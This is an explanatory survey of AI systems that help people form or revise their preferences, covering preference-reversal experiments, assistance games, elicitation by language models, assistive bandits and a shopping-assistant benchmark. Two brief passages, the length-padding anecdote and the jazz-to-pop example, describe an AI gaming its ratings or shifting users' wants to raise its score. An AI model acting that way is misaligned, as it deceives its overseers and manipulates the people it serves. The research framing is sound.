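# AI systems that help people revise their own preferences

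## Stated and considered preferences

Value learning is the branch of AI research that studies how a machine can find out what people want so that it can act accordingly. Most of its methods treat a person's preferences as already settled and infer them from choices, ratings or answers to questions. A smaller body of work allows that talking with an AI system may change what a person wants, either because they learn that an option is not what they thought it was or because they change their mind about what matters.

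That work requires distinguishing two senses of "what a person wants". A stated preference is what someone says they want when asked, before any help in thinking it over. A considered preference is what they would want after learning the relevant facts and thinking it through in a way they accept. In Clearer Thinking's *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (2024), a podcast interview, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving described a small case where the two may have differed. In early experiments at OpenAI, Irving and colleagues trained a language model on human ratings of its answers, which had a word limit. Raters liked long answers, so the model learned to reach the limit every time, and then to pick longer words as well. Once the researchers corrected for length, much of the apparent quality disappeared. The ratings were good evidence of stated preferences, but they didn't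 show considered preferences, because the raters might have changed their ratings if someone had pointed out the padding.

### Preferences that form while someone is asking

Long before language models, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein came to think that, for many decisions, people have no existing preference to report and instead form one during the choice or the conversation. Decision researchers call this process preference construction. *Knowing What You Want*, the three psychologists' 1980 essay, described a contrary "article of faith" among students of judgement that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about what is desirable and that careful questioning brings them out.

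Slovic (1995) argues in *The Construction of Preference* that people form their preferences in the process of choosing, at least when the choice is important, complex and unfamiliar, such as a choice of job, career, home or surgical treatment. He illustrates this with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third, whose view Slovic shares about such choices, says they are nothing until he calls them.

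The best-known evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) offered gamblers pairs of bets. In a typical pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth 9 chips on average, and each chip was worth 25 cents. Each gambler first chose one of the two bets, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, yet they put a higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

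Which bet a person prefers depends on whether they are asked to choose between the bets or to price them. This can cost people money. Suppose a gambler prices the long shot at 10 chips and the safer bet at 7, but picks the safer bet when choosing. An experimenter can sell them the long shot for 10, swap it for the safer bet, which they like better, and buy that back for 7. The gambler has then lost 3 chips without playing either bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some people kept to their pattern of answers even when it exposed them to this kind of loss.

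Carelessness explains the result poorly, because random mistakes should run in both directions. *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, an eye-tracking study, notes that people who choose the safer bet then price the long shot higher, often more than half the time, while the opposite pattern is much rarer. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the psychologists' work and ran their own experiments to discredit it, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers did eliminate them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, so practice can make people consistent. But hardly anyone gets to choose a career or an operation repeatedly with quick feedback.

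The leading explanation is that the form of a question affects what people pay attention to. Asking for a price makes them think about the dollar amounts, and the long shot has the larger prize. When experimenters replaced the cash with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Similar reversals occur in more serious choices. Slovic reports a study in which 67% of respondents, choosing between two road-safety programmes, took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

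*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) examines framing, the tendency of people to take more or less risk depending on whether the options appear as gains or as losses. In an experiment with 1,697 participants, incomplete and mismatched descriptions caused part of the effect, but some of it remained among people who read full descriptions of both options. An AI adviser therefore cannot make itself neutral just by describing every option completely.

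If people build many of their preferences on the spot, a considered preference cannot always be something already in the mind that only needs to be found. Fischhoff (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, holds that people construct specific preferences from more basic values, using cues from a world that may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. The resulting preferences can be judged against those basic values, though more than one preference may fit them. Robin Gregory, working with Lichtenstein and Slovic, compared the people who design value surveys to architects who build "a defensible expression of value", whereas the older view had treated them as archaeologists uncovering values that already existed.

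In the usual model of informed consent, the doctor supplies information and the patient supplies the preferences. The philosopher Douglas MacLean pointed out that this model fails if the patient's preferences form while the doctor is explaining the options, because the doctor is then helping to form them. He recommended that advisers do this consciously and without domination, but he offered no simple rules for it. An AI system that talks people through their decisions is in the doctor's position.

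### Changing the facts and changing the weights

A conversation can change what someone prefers in two different ways. For example, a person might be choosing between two jobs. Job A pays $20,000 more than Job B, and Job B has a 10-minute commute. The person gives a job 1 point for every extra $1,000 and subtracts half a point for every minute of commuting.

| What the person believes and values | Job A | Job B | Winner |
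|---|---|---|---|
| A's commute is 20 minutes; a minute costs 0.5 points | 20 − 10 = 10 | 0 − 5 = −5 | A |
| A's commute is 60 minutes; a minute costs 0.5 points | 20 − 30 = −10 | 0 − 5 = −5 | B |
| A's commute is 60 minutes; a minute costs 0.2 points | 20 − 12 = 8 | 0 − 2 = −2 | A |

Between the top row and the middle row, the person learns that the journey takes an hour. This changes their world model, meaning their beliefs about how things are and what their options would lead to, but not their weights. A minute of commuting still matters as much to them as $500 of pay. Between the middle row and the bottom row, the facts stay the same, but the person revises their values by deciding that a minute matters less, about as much as $200 of pay.

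An observer who sees only a person's choices will struggle to tell whether their beliefs or their preferences have changed. If the person first wants Job A and then switches to Job B, they may have learned that Job A's commute takes an hour. Or they may still believe it takes 20 minutes but have come to hate commuting, though that would change their choice only if each minute lowered a job's score by more than 2 points, four times the original figure. A system that assumes people know their commutes will conclude that this person has come to hate commuting, and will then turn down jobs on their behalf that they would have been glad to have.

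The two revisions also need different kinds of checking. A timetable can settle whether the journey takes 20 minutes or 60, but not whether each minute should subtract 0.5 points or 0.2, and it is much harder to tell whether a change to that weight is an improvement. The two revisions are not always separate. Someone who takes the train for a week and discovers that they enjoy reading on it has both learned a fact about themselves and lowered the weight they give to travel time.

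### The assistance game

The standard formal model of a helpful machine leaves no room for either revision. An assistance game is a model in which a person and an AI share one goal, which the AI must infer from the person's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the original definition, for a "human" and a "robot". Its main ingredients are these:

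- *s*, the state of the world, which both players see;
- *h* and *r*, the actions that the human and the robot take;
- *θ*, a number or list of numbers that fixes what the human wants (in the job example, the points per $1,000 and per minute);
- *R(s, h, r; θ)*, the reward, which is the same for both players.

The starting state and *θ* are chosen at random. The human sees *θ*, but the robot knows only how probable each value is. At every step, both act, both earn *R*, and the world moves to a new state. They aim to maximize total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The robot learns about *θ* from each human action by multiplying its old probability for each *θ* by the probability that a human with that *θ* would have taken that action, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

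Because the payoff is shared, the human has a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth *θ* and a staple 1 − *θ*. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that starts with no leaning either way, and expects the human to act as they would alone, will take two paperclips as a sign of a strong preference. It will make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot will make 50 of each, so the human gives up 0.04 and gains 3.2.

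The result depends on the human knowing that *θ* is 0.52. In the original definition, *θ* never changes and the human observes it before the first move. Both players also see the state, so the robot cannot know about an hour-long commute that the human is unaware of. In such a game, information passes only from the human to the robot.

Work published in 2026 mostly keeps this arrangement. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) states that the human knows the objective and the robot has to work it out. The paper addresses the difficulty of communicating that objective. In a block-building task, a robot that starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, and reads each human move as plain building, will finish the wrong shape whatever the human does. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on robots that choose which comparisons to show people, notes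 that reward learning typically treats the human teacher as optimal, or as optimal with random noise.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the person's preference differ from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant can't affect it. They also show that if an adversary can choose each new preference in response to earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits on learning to assist well. That adversary is a worst case, since a person in conversation is not trying to defeat the assistant, but the guarantees still don't cover interactions that shape what the person wants. Some researchers have departed from the standard model by building assistance games around a person who is still learning their own tastes.

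### Asking better questions

Elicitation means drawing out preferences that a person already has. *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking* (Carenini and Poole, 2002) discusses what preference construction implies for AI systems that elicit preferences. Language models have since made it possible to elicit preferences in ordinary conversation, as in Generative Active Task Elicitation (GATE), which Li, Tamkin and colleagues presented in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2025).

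They represent a person's preferences as a function *f* that gives the person's verdict on any case, such as whether they would like a given news article. A language model interviews the person, and a predictor then uses the transcript to produce a guess at that function, *f̂*. The ideal interview makes the following sum as small as possible on average:

α × (effort the interview costs the person) + β × (distance between *f* and *f̂*)

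The constants α and β set how much effort a given gain in accuracy is worth. In the experiments, GPT-4 interviewed people in one of three ways. It could make up examples for them to judge, such as an article on fusion cuisine. It could ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether they enjoy articles about health. Or it could ask open-ended questions, such as what their hobbies are and why they like them. Li and colleagues also tried free conversation early on, but the model tended to repeat itself or lose track of the task.

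The study had 388 participants, divided among these styles and several older methods. Each participant spent five minutes on one of three subjects, which were what articles they would want to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. They then judged a set of test cases (16 articles, 28 bread scenarios or 54 addresses), and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgements from the transcript. A method scored higher when GPT-4 gave more probability to the person's actual answers, and when that probability rose faster during the five minutes. Open-ended questions scored higher than written instructions and the older methods on articles and email addresses, and about the same as written instructions on the bread scenarios. People generally found the interviews no more tiring than writing instructions, and often less so.

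This method works for finding out what people would say, but it does not address whether they should say it. The target *f* is whatever the person answers right after the interview, so if someone has a mistaken belief about email addresses, an accurate model reproduces the mistake. That suits one of the study's purposes, finding out what a learner believes before teaching them, but it does not help someone who wants to choose well. The score also does not show whether the interview discovered a preference or created one. If an interviewer's questions gave the person a new idea and the person then judged the test cases by it, the prediction would score very well.

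Li and colleagues checked for something like this and concluded that elicitation "does not shift human preferences". For each test question, they compared the share of people who said yes after an interview with the share who said yes after writing instructions on their own, and the shares were generally close. This check does not fully support the conclusion, because it would miss people whose preferences shifted in opposite directions, and because the comparison group had just spent up to five minutes thinking about the subject. Users also reported that the interviews raised considerations they had not anticipated, which is how one would expect preference construction to begin.

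### Moves and kinds of dialogue

GATE's interviewer only asks for answers. A system meant to help someone think needs to do more, and its designers have to decide what it should do when. An AI's communication policy is the rule by which it decides what to ask, show, explain or argue at each point in a conversation. It can be pictured as a table that lists, for each possible conversation so far, the probability of each possible next move.

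With the two jobs, the system can use any of the usual methods. It can ask a question, such as what the person would do with the extra money. It can offer an example, such as a third job with an even longer journey and even higher pay, to see which they prefer. It might explain that the 20-minute figure holds only at weekends. It might also make a counter-argument, pointing out that they said earlier that they wanted their evenings free, and that Job A would take nearly two hours a day more in travel than they had...

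in mind with Job B. And a summary plays the person's view back to them so that they can correct it. Explanations mostly work on the world model. Examples and counter-arguments can reach the weights. After the casino experiments nobody should assume that questions and summaries leave everything as it was.

The purpose of a move depends on the kind of dialogue it belongs to. In an information-seeking dialogue, one party wants to find out something the other knows. GATE is a clear example. In a persuasion dialogue, each party tries to convince the other of its existing view. In a joint inquiry, neither party has the answer yet, and they reason towards one together.

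Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, argue that AI research should turn to joint inquiry. They say formal work on argument has mostly dealt with persuasion, which is adversarial by design. Inquiry needs different rules, which let two parties build a single argument together, each supplying a premise, and let a party attack its own argument, which would make no sense for someone trying to win.

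The method uses argument schemes from informal logic, which are templates for common patterns of reasoning. One such template is "in these circumstances, this action will achieve this goal and so promote this value." Each scheme comes with critical questions about its weak points, such as whether the circumstances hold or whether the action damages some other value. In the simplest example, an assistant offers a user beach holidays in Dubai and Miami. The user picks Miami, the assistant asks why, and the user cites an Amnesty International report on labour practices in Dubai. The assistant has learned an ethical preference that it can use again, but the user has not changed their mind.

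In another illustration, a user proposes making abortion illegal and, under questioning, rests the case on a right to life that all humans have. The system asks about a woman's right to choose, and when the user ranks the right to life higher, it asks why. In a variant, the system asks whether the user supports the death penalty. The user does, the system points out the contradiction, and the user narrows the principle so that it no longer covers people who have taken a life. The user has revised their values, or at least how they state them, to resolve an inconsistency in their own position. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues add that the system's role is to explore the space of ethical reasoning, not to win the user over to a particular judgement.

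The paper sets out a research programme, with no trial on users, and leaves open how to formalise the changes of belief that such moves produce. The proviso is also harder to keep than it sounds. In the abortion dialogue, every challenge the system raises is against the user's opening claim, and near the end it supplies studies linking women's right to choose with lower poverty in developing countries, along with articles that discuss them. Each of those moves is legitimate in an inquiry, but a system trying to persuade the user could have made the same moves in the same order.

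## Assisting a person who is still learning what they like

People also learn what they want by trying things. Someone new to a city finds out which café they like by visiting several. Many of the early visits are experiments, so an assistant that treats each one as evidence of a settled preference will keep sending them back to places they were only trying out. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) presents a simple formal model of helping such a person.

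### Bandit problems

A bandit problem takes its name from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines, each with its own unknown average payout. In each round they pull one arm and see what it pays. Trying unfamiliar machines can lose money, but a gambler who settles on one too early may never find the best.

Failure is usually measured by regret, which is the gap between the best machine's average payout and that of the machine the gambler pulled, added up over all rounds. If the best machine pays 0.8 on average, ten pulls of a machine that pays 0.4 add 4 to the regret. A strategy is consistent if its regret per round shrinks towards zero. The best strategies have a total regret that grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

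Chan and colleagues add a robot. The payout now stands for how much the person enjoys an option, and each round has three steps:

1. The person asks for an option, based on everything they have experienced so far.
2. The robot sees the request and pulls either that option or a different one.
3. The person sees which option the robot pulled and experiences the reward.

The robot shares the person's goal, as in an assistance game, but here the person doesn't know the goal at first either. The robot never sees the rewards. Chan and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps someone organise a desk and tries an arrangement the person would never have tried alone.

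### When help is possible

In this model, the robot can easily help someone who already knows what they like and only occasionally asks for the wrong thing. It pulls the arm the person has asked for most often, and its total expected regret stays bounded however long the game lasts.

The same robot can fail badly with a learner. Suppose a person knows how much they enjoy one option, is unsure about another, and always asks for whichever has looked better so far. After bad luck with the unfamiliar option, they ask for the familiar one and the robot supplies it, so neither ever learns more about the unfamiliar option, even if it is better. Chan and colleagues prove that this happens with positive probability, so the pair is not consistent.

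Some robot can make the pair consistent if the person requests the option with the best average so far more often than any other, which is a mild condition. The robot pulls every option on a fixed schedule, less and less often over time, and otherwise pulls the option the person has requested most. The scheduled pulls eventually give the person enough experience of every option that their most frequent request settles on the best one, and these pulls become a vanishing share of the rounds.

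The necessary condition concerns how much the person's requests reveal. Suppose there are *N* options, each equally likely at the start to be the best, and the robot's chance of pulling a wrong one at time *t* is at most *f*. Then the requests up to that time must carry at least

(1 − *f*) × log₂ *N* − 1

bits of information about which option is best, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. With 1,024 options and a 10% chance of error, that comes to 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 bits. With two options the formula gives a number at or below zero, so it rules nothing out.

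These two theorems are separate and do not cover every case. A person can be easy to help even if they do not meet the sufficient condition.

### Why a better learner can be harder to help

Chan and colleagues show that a person who learns well alone may not do well with help. A small example illustrates why. Ana and Ben each drink one of two teas every morning. One tea gives them a good morning 80% of the time and the other 40%, and at the start either tea could be the better one.

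Ana stays with a tea after a good morning and switches after a bad one, a strategy called win-stay-lose-shift. She switches away from the better tea after 20% of the mornings she drinks it and from the worse tea after 60%, so in the long run she drinks the better one on three-quarters of mornings. Over 100 days, she has about 10 fewer good mornings than if she always drank the better tea, and her choices don't improve with experience.

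Ben drinks green tea for ten days, then black tea for ten days, and sticks with whichever gave him more good mornings. He loses 4 good mornings during the trial. He also has about a 3% chance of settling on the wrong tea, which brings his average loss to about 5 good mornings. On his own, Ben does twice as well as Ana.

Suppose each of them now has a robot that knows their habits and the two percentages, but not which percentage belongs to which tea. If the robot served Ana green tea yesterday, she asks for green today if yesterday went well and black if it went badly. The robot can therefore infer from her requests how every morning went, and serve the tea that her whole history favours, even when one bad cup has made her ask for the other. Her expected loss falls from about 10 good mornings to a little over 1.

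Ben's first 20 requests are the same whatever he experiences, so the robot can only guess until day 21. They lose an average of 0.2 good mornings for each day of guessing, or at least 4 in total. The robot's help can save Ben about one good morning, while it saves Ana almost nine.

In general, when every reward is either good or bad, a robot that helps a win-stay-lose-shift person can match the lowest regret that anyone could achieve while seeing the rewards directly. Chan and colleagues point out that the robot could do just as well with a person who always asks for one fixed option after a good result and another after a bad result. That person's requests are effectively ratings, so saying "I liked that one" would give the robot the same information without requiring the person to choose badly.

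The result also depends on the robot knowing how the person turns experiences into requests. Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, drop that assumption and reach a more intuitive conclusion. Their recommender offers two items at a time to a user who chooses between them using a current, imperfect estimate of their own taste. The recommender knows only roughly how fast those estimates improve. The upper bound on its regret rises as the user learns more slowly, and if the user's learning never converges, regret grows linearly with time.

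### Experiments with simulated learners

Chan and colleagues tested their theory on simulated people. Each game had four options and lasted 50 rounds, and each option gave a reward of 1 or 0 with its own fixed probability. They trained a separate neural network to act as the robot for each way the simulated person learned, and averaged the results over 100,000 games.

Besides win-stay-lose-shift, they used four learning strategies. An epsilon-greedy learner picks the option that has done best so far, but has a 10% chance of picking at random. Thompson sampling picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. The upper-credible-limit strategy, which psychologists have used to model people, favours options that might turn out well and adds some randomness to the choice. The Gittins index is close to the mathematical optimum. The table shows how much reward the robot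 added or removed over a game.

| How the person learns | Robot trained for that learner | Robot that assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With a robot's help, the win-stay-lose-shift learner reached a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided strategy. The Gittins learner had little room to improve and did slightly worse with help. This loss comes from the robot's imperfect training, since a robot that carried out every request would have matched the unaided result. In four cases out of five, learners did worse with a robot that assumed they already knew what they liked than with no robot.

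Chan and colleagues also measured how much information the requests carried about the best option after five rounds. Across 12 strategies, regret after help tended to be lower when the requests carried more information (correlation −0.82). Randomness in a person's choices made the person harder to help, because the robot could not distinguish an experiment from a preference.

A robot trained for the wrong kind of learner often did harm. Only the robot trained for the epsilon-greedy learner helped that learner, and the robots trained for the other four kinds of learner all made it worse off. The robot trained for epsilon-greedy learners handled mismatches best, since it also helped learners using any of the four weaker strategies. Nobody knows in advance which strategy a real person follows, and no real people took part in these experiments.

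In another version, the robot moved first in each round and either pulled an option itself or let the person choose. Ana's kind of signalling was less appealing here because the person's choices now took effect and a bad one had consequences. The trained robot began by pulling options evenly so that the person could experience them all, then watched what the person chose, and finally pulled the apparent favourite itself. A robot trained for a person who already knew their own taste skipped the first stage.

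### Discovery without revision

The robot in this model intercepts choices but cannot talk, so it cannot ask how a morning went, explain what an option is like or say why it is serving something the person did not request. Regret depends only on the reward from each option, so the robot incurs no penalty for overruling someone, though a real person might mind a great deal.

The true rewards are also fixed, so only a person's estimate of how much they like green tea can change. In the earlier example of the two jobs, the person could learn from experience how unpleasant a long commute is, but could not decide that commuting should matter less. Fixed rewards make success easy to define, because the considered preference is the option with the highest average reward, and more experience brings the person closer to it. If preferences form during the choice, as the psychologists' experiments suggest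 they often do, there may be no fixed average to learn.

Later work on people who are still learning has mostly kept the rewards fixed and studied what an observer can infer. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that an observer relies on the person's exploration to estimate the rewards, so a person who explores less reveals less. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of a film recommender whose user tries several genres before discovering that they love thrillers. They prove that if the observer knows only that the person's average regret shrinks to zero, it can hope to learn the person's best option but not how much they like the others. For example, someone who picks the same genre every night might love it or might like all genres equally.

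An observer may be unable to identify even the best option if the person is mistaken. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) do not assume that the learner's beliefs are right. They aim to recover only those beliefs, meaning how much better the person currently thinks one option is than another. Their method works while the person is still switching between options and fails once they settle on one. In the terms used here, it recovers something close to a stated preference. None of these observers can act. Abdel Sadek and colleagues name Chan and colleagues' paper as the closest to their own and leave moving from watching to helping for future work.

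### Recent assistance games

The most capable assistants to come out of this theory help people who already know their goal. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the target house, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. The assistant uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, then searches through possible moves using those predictions.

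The AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house when working with a simulated builder, and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%. Real participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. The AssistanceZero assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. But the target house never changed during a game, so a player could remove a block to correct the assistant but not because they had changed their mind about the house.

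The method in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building paper relies even more on the person knowing their goal. Their robot assumes that the person picks each move partly as a signal. If every possible goal has its own signalling move, and signalling takes the person no extra effort, the robot can identify the goal from a single move. But if someone put down a block just to see how it looked, the robot would read the same signal and finish a shape the person had not chosen.

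Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model a different kind of uncertainty, in which the user has fixed preferences but may reject a good proposal because the change is too large to evaluate. The assistant's best way to learn how large a change the user can evaluate is often to make a proposal that the user will probably reject.

In one game, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences follow a preset sequence. This is closer to the case of a person who changes their mind, though the person in the game always knows their current preference. For any such sequence, their algorithms do at least about 63% as well as the best fixed pair of strategies, minus a per-round shortfall that shrinks towards zero.

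A small case shows why the sequence of preferences needs to be fixed in advance. Suppose the person has one of three preferences in each round and can send one of only two signals to help the assistant name it. A fixed code that ignores the rarest preference would be right in at least two-thirds of rounds. But an opponent who sees every earlier round can always pick a next preference that the person and assistant will get right at most half the time. They then score at least one-sixth of a point per round less than the fixed code, however long they practise.

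The restriction matters for a friendly assistant too. Regret compares what the pair earned with what another strategy would have earned on the same sequence of preferences. If an explanation or suggestion changes what the person wants next, another strategy would have produced a different sequence, and regret no longer measures how well the person could have done.

An assistant that can influence a person's preferences could also raise its score by changing them. Suppose it can satisfy a wish for jazz 60% of the time and a wish for pop 90% of the time. With a fixed sequence, it can raise its score with a jazz lover only by getting better at finding jazz. If its suggestions can turn the jazz lover into a pop lover, its score rises from 0.6 to 0.9 without any improvement in its service. The score does not depend on whether the person is glad to have changed.

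## Teaching shoppers enough to know what they want

If its designers decide beforehand what a person will end up wanting, an assistant gains nothing by trying to change those wants. It can affect only how many of them the person works out. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) built a test of AI shopping assistants this way in *Beyond Expert Users*. They argue that such assistants usually treat the customer as an expert who could state any preference if asked. Someone buying their first hiking boots may be unable to say whether they want a waterproof membrane because they don't know what it does, and asking more questions won't help until someone explains it.

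Their model of this kind of customer, CoPref, starts from a target item, written *x\**, which the customer would pick if all their preferences were fully formed. The target has features such as price and weight. The preference state *S_t* is the set of features on which the customer has formed a preference by turn *t* of the conversation. Features can be added to this set but not removed. For example, the customer has no view about weight until it enters *S_t*, after which they want whatever weight the target has.

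### Questions, examples and explanations

CoPref sorts features into three kinds, with names borrowed from economics. Economists distinguish qualities that a buyer can check before buying, qualities that the buyer discovers through use, and qualities that are hard to judge even afterwards. In CoPref, the same names describe what a customer needs before they can form a preference:

- A *search* feature is one on which the customer already has a settled view, so a question is enough to bring it out.
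- An *experience* feature is one the customer can't judge in the abstract but can react to in a concrete item, so the assistant has to show an example.
- A *credence* feature means nothing to the customer until they understand it, so the assistant has to give an explanation.

An example or an explanation can also bring out a search feature, but a question cannot bring out the other two kinds. Which kind a feature belongs to depends on the person, so for an experienced hiker, the membrane is a search feature.

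Suppose a beginner is shopping for boots, and the target is a light, ankle-high pair with a flexible sole and no membrane, for under $150. The target has six features, counting the type of product. At the start the shopper knows only that they want hiking boots, so *S*₁ = {type}.

The assistant first asks about budget and height. The shopper has a budget but has never thought about height, so *S*₂ = {type, price}. The assistant then shows them a heavy, high boot and a light, ankle-high one, and points out the differences in weight and height. The shopper sees at once that they want the lighter, lower boot, so *S*₃ = {type, price, height, weight}.

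The assistant then asks whether the shopper wants a membrane. The shopper has no idea, so *S*₄ is the same as *S*₃. The assistant explains that a membrane keeps rain out but also traps sweat and makes a wet boot dry more slowly. The shopper, who walks mostly in hot, dry places, decides against one, and *S*₅ = {type, price, height, weight, membrane}. Nobody has mentioned the sole, so the conversation ends with five of the six preferences formed. If the assistant had only asked questions, the conversation would have ended with two preferences formed, no matter how many questions it asked.

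### Twenty-five people and a sweater

To check whether people divide features this way, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 participants to imagine buying a sweater with the help of an AI assistant. Each participant answered direct questions about ten features, including neckline, material and price. They could state a preference, say they didn't care, ask to see examples, or ask what the feature meant. Those who asked for help then had another chance to answer.

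Saracay and colleagues report that the answers supported their model, in which a question can fail where an example or explanation works. The answers also led them to divide the features separately for each simulated shopper in their test.

The study is weaker evidence about the quality of the preferences. The researchers counted any typed answer as a preference formed, and they never asked anyone the question a second time without help, so some people might have typed an answer the second time even without it. No one bought or wore a sweater. The experiments on preference construction show that the wording of a question easily changes people's choices, so a taste in necklines formed from a handful of pictures may depend on which pictures people saw. The participants were mostly under 30, and the researchers recruited them by word of mouth.

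### How the benchmark works

CoShop is a benchmark that tests how well AI assistants help CoPref customers find a product. It uses real catalogues of clothes from H&M, films from MovieLens and books from Goodreads, each with about 26,000 to 39,000 items. Every catalogue comes with 100 simulated users, each based on a real customer's history. The target for a clothes shopper is that customer's most recent purchase. For films and books, it is a recent title the customer rated at least four out of five.

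The task has four stages:

1. In the conversation, the assistant has up to five turns with the shopper. It may ask 20 questions and show 10 items.
2. In the research stage, it searches the catalogue alone and can look at up to 250 items.
3. It writes a report recommending five of them.
4. The shopper picks one item from the report, using only the preferences they have formed by then.

Three measures show where things go wrong. State completeness is the share of the target's features on which the shopper has formed a preference by the end of the conversation, which is five-sixths in the boot example. Agent recall is how often the target appears among the five recommendations. Team accuracy, the main measure, is how often the shopper picks the target. It can't be higher than agent recall, but it can be lower if the shopper doesn't recognise the target among the recommendations.

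To decide which features are of which kind, Saracay and colleagues compared each customer's past purchases with the catalogue. For each feature of the target, they calculated

*s* = log₂ (share of the catalogue with this value ÷ share of the customer's purchases with this value)

If *s* is below −1, the value's share of the customer's past purchases is more than twice its share of the catalogue, and the feature counts as a search feature. If *s* is at least −1 but below 1, it is an experience feature. If *s* is 1 or more, or the customer has never bought anything with that value, it is a credence feature. Suppose the target is black and 20% of the catalogue is black. If half of a customer's past purchases were black, *s* is about −1.3 and colour is a search feature. If 25% were black, it is an experience feature, and if 5% were black, it is a credence feature.

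Asking shoppers questions can therefore accomplish little. About 37 features are relevant to the average clothes shopper: 6 search features, 21 or 22 experience features and 9 credence features. For films and books, the number is about 88, and fewer than one in ten is a search feature.

### Results

Saracay and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 mini and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI. They also ran two easier versions of the task. In one, the assistant received the shopper's complete preferences at the start. In the other, every feature was a search feature, so the assistant could in principle learn every preference by asking questions. The table's first three columns of figures show team accuracy and the last shows state completeness in the full benchmark, all averaged over the three catalogues.

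| Model | Told every preference | Every feature answerable | Full benchmark | Preferences formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 51% | 28% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74% | 30% | 19% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 57% | 28% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 65% | 36% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 33% | 16% | 23% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's preferences, but only about 28% when it had to help the shopper work them out. In the second case, the highest score on any one catalogue was GPT-5.2's 56% on clothes. GPT-4.1 mini scored highest on films, at 46%, and on books, at 20%.

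Some of the low scores in the first column came from models hitting their limits. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran out of room for text in 96 of 100 runs on films and 96 of 100 on books, and GPT-4.1 mini often kept searching after its budget had run out and never gave an answer. Those two rows are therefore weak evidence of how much the conversation itself lowered scores.

GPT-4.1 mini, one of the smaller models tested, did best in the full benchmark and got shoppers to form the most preferences. It typically used all five turns of a conversation, while the larger models tended to stop talking early and start searching. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. Saracay and colleagues suggest that the larger models were too cautious about taking up the user's time.

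GPT-5.2 also used a fifth of its questions to confirm things the shopper had already said. One simulated shopper wanted a plain black T-shirt, then became interested in a floral print. GPT-5.2 then asked, one after another, whether they still wanted a crew neck, short sleeves, no pocket, no hood, no lining, no sportswear, a men's medium and a price under $30.

Models explained technical features only when a shopper asked, even though the instructions described all three situations and recommended explaining a feature when the user lacked the knowledge to judge it. In one sample conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared cotton, chiffon, linen and stretch fabrics at the shopper's request, and the shopper decided they wanted cotton. The model then ended the conversation without ever showing them a dress, and failed to find the target.

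The missing explanations can account for only part of the shortfall. Credence features make up about a quarter of the total for clothes and about a tenth for films, so an assistant that never explained anything could still reach roughly 75% completeness on clothes and 90% on films. The best observed figures were 54% and 40%. A well-described example could therefore have helped people form most of the missing preferences.

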